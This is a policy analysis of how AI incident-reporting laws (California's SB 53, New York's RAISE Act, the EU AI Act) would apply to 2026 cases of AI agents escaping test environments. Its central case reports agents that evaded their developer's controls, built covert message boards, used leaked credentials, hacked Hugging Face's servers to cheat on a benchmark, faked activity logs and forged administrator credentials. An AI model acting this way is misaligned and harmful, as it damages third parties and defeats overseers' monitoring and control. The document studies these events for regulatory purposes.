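Law could make external reviewers' access harder to revoke. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The first exception compares the model with an earlier one, so how well it resists drift depends on which earlier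 model the developer may choose. The second is easier to use when evaluators are scarce, but the developer then has to account for the added uncertainty.

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to commission independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill.

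## California's SB 53 and the AI agent attacks it did not cover

California's legislators removed independent audits from SB 53 before passing it but kept a duty to report serious incidents to the state. That duty took effect on 1 January 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, and a state official told legislators that the law had not required OpenAI to report the break-in.

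### What a developer must report

The duty falls on every frontier developer. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, defines this as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- **Weights:** someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
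- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

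A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. According to the reporting section on Counsel Stack, the report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later. Members of the public can also file reports, but Cal OES doesn't have to review them.

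Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.

The state's public records law does not apply to the incident reports or the summaries, so outsiders will see very little of them. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

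Penalties depend on severity and go up to $1 million per violation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*. The law firm's summary lists three kinds of critical safety incident but omits deception, the only kind a developer may have to report before anyone is harmed.

### How harm entered the definitions

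The bill was broader in the summer of 2025 than the law that was enacted. The table compares the law with the version in the 16 July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

| Incident | Bill in July 2025 | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any unauthorised access, change or theft | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Catastrophe | Over 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Over 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage |
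| Loss of control | Causing death, injury, or damage to money or property | Causing death or bodily injury |
| Deception | Any, outside a test designed to elicit it | Only if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

Most of the change came in amendments dated 5 September 2025. The committee's second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) of 11 September, lists thirteen ways legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". One was to limit some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential. The July bill would have required developers to publish them.

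The committee had approved the wider bill in July, but the Assembly then substantially amended it, so the committee had to hear it again on 11 September, as its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The new text was less than a week old, and the committee's staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

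Business groups still thought the bill too strict. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) quotes a joint letter from the state Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, which objected that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, that a $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and that companies should have at least 60 days to correct a violation. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that without such a law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

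The redrafting left California with at least one inconsistency, because the law now has two definitions of "critical safety incident." In Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, part of the law's whistleblower chapter, a theft of weights still counts as one if it damages property.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published two accounts of the attack: *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and a longer technical report. The events began in May with agents that had no internet access for many of their tasks. They could, however, install software from Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package store, which was connected to the internet.

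On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file in Artifactory. Four days later another agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had got Artifactory to reach the internet for them, partly by using information from these notes.

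A month later, agents working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, gained administrator access to Artifactory and used it so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, fixed the flaws it had found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were online again through a different flaw and had built a new message board out of folder names.

The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Agents guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions. On 10 July one agent found the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the others.

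Between 11 and 13 July the agents used previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Some refused. One agent reasoned that the activity was "clearly unethical". A second had doubts but dropped them when another agent posted "GO".

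The attack gained the agents nothing. Most of them already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that OpenAI's version of the grading program would also check how they had found it.

From 13 to 19 July the agents returned to OpenAI's network. They gained administrator control of a research cluster and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, but agents had been bypassing OpenAI's controls for about ten weeks.

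### Who noticed

OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this early. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some agents going online without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. On-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

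After the crash in July, responders found that someone had taken over Artifactory with administrator rights. But the leaders of the response either did not know about the message board or did not understand what it meant. OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning covered many of its training runs but not these tests. OpenAI later found that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

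Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's network led to a new investigation. A day later, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

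The advice of 27 June resembles NASA's decisions on the O-rings. People whose job was to respond saw the warning sign, described it accurately and let the work continue. Habituation could explain this, since OpenAI calls cheating by agents a common problem in training and testing. So could an on-call engineer's ordinary reluctance to halt a run. The events of 5 July look more like Vaughan's structural secrecy, because the people with the authority to act did not know what others in the company had already seen.

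OpenAI responded much more strongly once it knew about Hugging Face. It shut down the internal research model that had done most of the hacking, locked away its weights, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It also replaced the kind of judgement that had failed in June with a rule: for the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when someone needed a reason to stop the run.

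OpenAI also let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days. They concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July, and the terms of their work excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation. They therefore could not assess the advice of 27 June in their report.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

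On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He was clearly right under three of the four definitions.

The definition about weights does not apply, because the agents took credentials, data and code rather than weights, and nobody was injured. The definition about catastrophe does not apply either, because the agents killed nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage. They did carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evade their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct the law lists.

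The loss-of-control category also fits, except that it requires death or bodily injury. The July 2025 wording would probably have changed the outcome, because it counted "damage to rights in money or property", and Hugging Face had lost private data and had to replace stolen credentials.

The law's deception provision is much harder to rule out. According to Mission Local's summary of the outside investigation, agents left one another secret messages, faked parts of their own activity logs and forged administrator credentials. The statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and ExploitGym measures hacking. Mission Local describes the exclusion more broadly, as applying to incidents in any evaluation, which would exclude the attack. However, the message board began in ordinary training, before any of the agents involved in the attack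 had started on the test.

A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that the agents wanted test answers and were not trying to deceive OpenAI, and that tricking software is not the same as deceiving a company. The lawyer could also say that the attack did not show "materially increased catastrophic risk". That second argument would be awkward for OpenAI, which called the attack "unprecedented" in its first public statement, OpenAI (2026), and later a "warning shot" for the world. The law also does not say what the risk must have increased from. If a developer compares each incident with the last one, the baseline moves each time.

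Cal OES told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity breach. That describes the law fairly, but an attack by hundreds of agents on another company is quite different from an ordinary breach. The state could have read the deception clause more broadly and asked for a report.

Under SB 53, the developer first judges whether an incident qualifies. It must explain why any incident it reports qualifies, but it files nothing if it decides an incident doesn't.

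### The other incidents

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, Axios reported. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover any of these incidents.

On 28 July, OpenAI said it had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, but had found a small number of cases in which models used exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services. In September it disclosed six more incidents, which CBS News reported in *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. By 16 October, Fortune had counted 19 cases published by OpenAI, most of them from May or June.

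In one of the breaches, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June. The government did not hear of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A breach of health records with minor effects is close to a textbook precursor event. It would not have triggered California's law either, unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk.

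These disclosures suggest that publicity can counter habituation for a while. Most of the incidents happened before the Hugging Face attack became public, and OpenAI disclosed them afterwards, when it was looking harder and had more to lose by staying silent. But the companies chose what to disclose and when, each by its own standard, so nobody can tell from the disclosures whether agents were escaping more or less often.

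### OpenAI's request to amend the law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

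This definition does not require death or injury, and the word "could" extends it to attempts. It would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and probably the Medicare breach. But it applies only to third parties, so it would have missed most of the earlier signs, including the message board, the takeover of Artifactory and the reading of 956 secrets, which all took place on OpenAI's own systems. A developer following this rule would still come to treat break-outs inside its own network as a private matter.

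*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, on a possible commercial motive for the request. Kimura argued that the extra staff and monitoring could create a "moat" that protects established companies from smaller ones, though he thought the rules might also be necessary. OpenAI had used the same argument against state rules a year earlier, when it warned Governor Gavin Newsom that young companies often could not absorb the costs. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI was amused by OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 but welcomed its request for more regulation. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers, and that it helps for them to hear it from OpenAI.

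The request seems to have come too late for the legislature to act on it in 2026, since the session was in its last days and ended on 31 August. On 9 September, Mission Local was still describing the reporting duty in its original form. The Assembly's privacy committee listed an *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025* for 27 October.

### The Midas Project's complaint

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, whether or not a violation causes harm. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded companies on their Seoul commitments, argued in September that OpenAI had violated this requirement at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

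In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would place the model in one of three risk tiers in each category, and the tier would determine the safeguards. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but assigned no tiers in any of their system cards.

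OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices match specific legal requirements. This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which OpenAI did assess under the framework, but weaker for loss of control, which is not one of the framework's categories. When OpenAI released Astra two months after the Hugging Face attack, it therefore seems to have left out the assessment most relevant to that attack.

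If a court agreed with the Midas Project on all three releases and imposed the maximum penalty each time, OpenAI would owe $3 million. That is 0.6 per cent of $500 million, the minimum annual revenue for a company to count as large under the law. The precedent matters more than the money, because a company that can ignore its published tiers can let them drift without rewriting them. At the hearing in August, Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

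### The Attorney General's suit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes these allegations, none of which a court has yet tested:

- OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, so the attack was "entirely foreseeable".
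- In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources.
- It misled customers and the public by assuring them that it ran such tests under strict control, and it did not follow its own internal policies.
- It admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- It obstructed the state's investigation, answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

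OpenAI had given its account of the attack in August. It accepted that the incident "should never have occurred" and that it should have responded more quickly to some early signals. But it said that it had tested and validated the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agents worked, and that the agents had escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. But in OpenAI's published account, its own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, and it contacted Hugging Face the next day after finding the credentials.

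Bonta brought the case under two general laws. Public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community, and California's unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. Neither law depends on 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, so the state could sue over an attack that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report.

However, a lawsuit is a poor substitute for an alarm. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and the case could take years. Its main contribution so far may be the figure of 80, compared with the 19 cases the company had published a month earlier. The two figures may count different things, but the larger one came out only because an official with subpoena power asked for it.

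### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, took a different approach to incidents. It defined a safety incident as either actual critical harm or one of several failures that give "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The failures included a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The Hugging Face attack and the takeover of Artifactory in June would each have matched at least two of these.

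The deadline was also shorter, at 72 hours compared with California's 15 days. If counted from the alert of 27 June, it would have expired on 30 June, eleven days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. California's deadline would have expired on 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

New York's law does not apply until 1 January 2027, so it was no help in 2026. Its wide definition of an incident may not help much after that either, because Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the basis of agreed amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The 72-hour deadline survived, but it applies only to incidents that meet the definition, and New York's law will miss the same incidents as California's to the extent that it has adopted California's wording.

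### Should a threshold wait for harm?

The first argument for waiting is that Cal OES would receive more reports than anyone had time to read. Agents under test probe their surroundings all the time, so requiring developers to report every attempt would produce thousands of reports. The legislature's analysts expected the office's work under SB 53 to cost perhaps the low millions of dollars a year. Too many reports can also produce habituation, because an official who has closed 200 harmless files will probably not read the next one closely.

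Harm is also easier to define than risk, because a company knows whether someone has died, but engineers can disagree about whether an incident made a catastrophe more likely. The business groups made a related argument about the bill's whistleblower clause, saying that researchers often disagree about which experiments are risky. They also worried that criminals or foreign governments could steal sensitive reports from the state. A broad reporting duty would put descriptions of many unrepaired flaws in one place.

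Harm is a poor measure of how badly a safeguard has failed, so a threshold based on harm depends partly on luck. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for test answers. If they had guessed that a hospital's computers held the answers, the same failure could have injured patients, and OpenAI would then have had to report it.

This gap also leaves the state without a record of such incidents. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, after eight members of Congress had called its concerns hypothetical. Without reports of near misses, Cal OES can't see a hypothetical danger becoming a real one. If no developer has filed a report by the end of 2026, the agency's first annual summary will list no incidents, even though it covers the year of the Hugging Face attack.

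On balance, the objections to a harm-based threshold are stronger, because most of the arguments for it are arguments against requiring immediate, detailed reports of everything. California could keep the 15-day report for serious cases and ask only for numbers on the rest. Large developers already send Cal OES confidential summaries about internal use, normally every quarter. Each summary could include a count of the times an agent left its test environment, reached the internet without permission or entered someone else's system. These counts would take developers little time to report and would reveal little if stolen. If the definitions stayed the same from year to year, the state would also have a baseline for tracking changes over time.

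## The EU AI Act's incident reporting

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. California did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Developers of the most powerful models have had to report serious incidents under the Act since 2 August 2025, five months before California's duty took effect. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only the EU and China had adopted such a duty for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

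### Two reporting duties

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Systemic risk, in the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, is specific to the most capable models and could affect the whole EU market through their reach or through harm that spreads at scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can amend the criteria as the technology changes. A public body therefore controls this threshold, rather than the companies whose models it classifies.

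The article requires the provider of such a model to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible remedies (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The provider reports to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers normally report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred.

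The Act has one definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49). An AI system's malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act's list is much wider than California's. A single serious injury is enough to require a report, and so is serious damage to property. The third outcome could cover an agent that reads people's private records, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. But all four outcomes are harms, and the Act doesn't define how bad "serious" is. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers high-risk systems, describes reporting as an "early warning system" for spotting harmful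 patterns. Because reporting starts only after harm occurs, it can give early warning only of more harm of the same kind.

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the first major amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force that summer. It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 is still in the Act, but it has little to apply to until the rules that make a system high-risk take effect. The Commission had proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, a reason unrelated to the hazard. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 55.

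### Deadlines and reports

Article 55 doesn't give a number of days for reporting incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines in its Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk. The table compares these deadlines with those in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the official consolidated text.

| What the incident involves | Code of practice (for Article 55) | Article 73 |
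|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days | No separate category |
| A death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |

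Under the Code, the days run from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

The first report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response, and its recommendations to the authorities. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report adds an analysis of root causes, including any safeguards that failed, and describes any related patterns from the developer's monitoring, such as data on near misses.

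Near misses therefore reach the AI Office only as background to a serious incident. A developer with fifty near misses and no serious incident has nothing to file. Under a similar rule, NASA would have reported its history of O-ring erosion only after the loss of Challenger.

The five-day category is the exception, because a cybersecurity breach can count without any injury. This category makes the Code much better than SB 53 at catching precursor events, although the Code leaves "serious" undefined here too. The Code also calls for developers to look for incidents in outside sources, such as press reports and research papers, and to make it easy for users and others to report problems.

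The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 and made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This makes it less risky for a company to file early, when it still doesn't know how bad an incident is.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The list of signatories the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign any of it. Developers that don't sign must still comply with Article 55, but they have no fixed deadline for doing so.

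### How developers define acceptable risk

Signatories also promise to decide in advance which risks they will accept. For each systemic risk, such as cyber offence or loss of control, a developer defines risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The developer explains how it uses the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and allows a safety margin for abilities its tests may have missed. It may keep developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

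The rule that signatories must keep a written tier above the level their current models have reached resembles Anthropic's promise, dropped in March 2025, to define each level before its models reached it. A signatory can comply by adding a higher tier whenever a model reaches the top one, so the rule does not ensure that reaching a tier leads to any action.

The Code also lets a developer use other criteria if it considers tiers unsuitable. In June 2026, xAI replaced its numerical limits with "risk acceptance criteria" that use the Code's vocabulary but leave out the measurable part.

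Developers make these choices, though the AI Office can question them. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the Office has little power over the definitions it enforces against, and that these definitions are hard to compare between companies. Providers decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. If providers filled it in consistently each year, it would also show when a company had started to accept weaker evidence.

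### What the Commission can do

The duties in Article 55 applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has had three main powers besides fines. It can demand documents (Article 91). It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to the source code (Article 92). It can also ask a provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93).

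The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can prompt an evaluation without an incident by issuing an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. This part of the Act is best placed to resist habituation because the experts work outside the companies and can act before anyone is hurt.

Fines go up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission can also fine a provider for refusing corrective measures or supplying incomplete information.

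How often the Commission uses its powers may matter more than the size of the fines. According to official guidance summarised in the EU AI Act Newsletter, the AI Office's main tool remains a "technical compliance dialogue" with the provider, with formal powers for cases where dialogue is insufficient. Article 55 does not require the Commission to act on a report, whereas Article 73 gives a national authority seven days to take appropriate measures after receiving one. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* adds that the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident, so the regulator relies mostly on the developer's own findings.

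### Which incidents OpenAI reported

OpenAI's incidents from 2026 show how much reporting depends on the company's own interpretation of its duty. OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face. It did not report the incident involving RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). A week earlier, independent security researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May, and said that the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

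Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the third incident. Its agents occupied a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to one another. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported in September that the Commission had confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Euractiv wrote later that month that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both outlets seem to have relied on the same warning by a Commission spokesman that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot determine whether one exists.

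Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may read "serious incident" narrowly, since the only case it clearly reported was the worst one. That reading is defensible under the Act. Nobody has shown that the agents on the wiki stole anything or did measurable damage, and The Next Web notes that harmless misbehaviour has no obvious reporting deadline. But a narrow reading would also do the least to prevent drift, because the wiki incident was an early sign of the behaviour that preceded the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents used other people's systems as a message board.

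Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the wiki. A deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident does not protect against incidents the developer misses, and it gives developers a slight incentive not to look for them.

On 16 September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster and disclosed several more. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still said that companies decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out.

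### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission asked, among other security questions, whether developers run models in environments they cannot break out of.

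The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as the recipients. The requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and break-ins at three other organisations by an Anthropic model during testing. The AI Office sent them because it was not satisfied with the information the two companies had volunteered. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Scientific Panel had warned Virkkunen the week before that leading developers' security was inadequate for the models they were building, and that many incidents might be going unreported.

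On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It wanted to know, among other things, whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU.

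At this pace, a formal investigation would open about five months after the attack. That is slow for an alarm, but the Commission did escalate from voluntary documents to formal demands when the documents fell short, even though the break-ins had injured nobody.

### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

Both break-ins happened during testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a provider puts a model on the market. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, Article 2(8) excludes such work from the Act's scope, and Article 3(63) excludes models used only for such work from the definition of a general-purpose model.

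Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as in service because it escaped from a test, and thought the drafters had never envisaged such escapes. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, also concludes that the attack probably falls outside the reporting duty. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released, which gives this view some support.

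A Commission official answered that the AI Office would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, and Euronews reports that the Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a better argument that the Act should apply than that it does. How Article 2(8) applies depends on whether the provider has put the model on the market, and the article does not mention where the effects of a test are felt.

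A narrower and stronger argument is that the exemption for testing before release should not cover a model already on sale. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, pointed out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 may extend this argument, since they treat all later development from one large training run as part of the same model's life. If OpenAI's research model came from the same run as a product, the Commission could treat the two as one model.

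Another argument concerns internal use. A provider that builds a model into its own commercial system has placed the model on the market, unless it uses the model only for internal processes. The European Commission's questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), deny that exception to models with systemic risk. This supports the view that legislators did not want companies to avoid regulation by keeping powerful models internal. But the provider must still have made a system available or put it into service, so Scannell's objection applies here too.

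The Commission could also investigate the preparation for the incident rather than the incident itself. Bloomberg's sources said the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such a failure.

The argument from GPT-5.6 Sol seems sufficient for the Hugging Face attack, but Scannell's reading fits the text better for an attack that involves only an unreleased model. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) similarly conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but future incidents may not be. Whether the AI Office hears of an escape could then depend on which model the developer was testing. The reporting duty would be weakest for unreleased models, which are usually the most capable and the ones whose behaviour the developer knows least about.

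The risk of flooding regulators with trivial reports is a reasonable argument for exempting research, but a much weaker one once an agent has left the laboratory and entered someone else's computers.

### A break-in that injures nobody

An invented example shows how the rules fit together. A developer that has signed the Code sells a model in Europe that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. During a hacking test, an agent running on that model escapes the test environment and, on 3 March, enters the servers of a Dutch parcel company. It copies some passwords and leaves. On 12 March the developer's staff realise that the agent was theirs.

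The model is above the computing threshold and already on sale, so Article 55 probably applies. Article 73 doesn't, because the agent is not a high-risk product.

The developer then has to decide whether the incident was serious. Nobody was hurt, and the parcels kept moving. Replacing passwords costs money, but perhaps not enough to count as serious harm to property, and the agent breached fundamental-rights law only if it accessed personal data. If the Act's four outcomes were the only test, the developer could decide not to report. The Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches makes that decision much harder to justify.

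The first report is due at the AI Office by 17 March, five days after the staff found out, with a copy to the Dutch authorities if appropriate. If the developer sends the report that day and is still investigating, it must send an update by 14 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June. Article 55 does not require the developer to tell the public or the parcel company.

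Small changes to the facts alter the answer.

| Changed fact | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| It has not signed the Code | Report a serious incident "without undue delay", with no fixed number of days |
| The agent ran on a model it has never released | Report, on the Commission's view; nothing, on Scannell's |
| The agent left messages on a disused website and took nothing | Probably nothing, and there is no clear deadline if it does report |
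| The agent took over servers in the developer's own network | Report within five days, but only if this was a serious cybersecurity breach |
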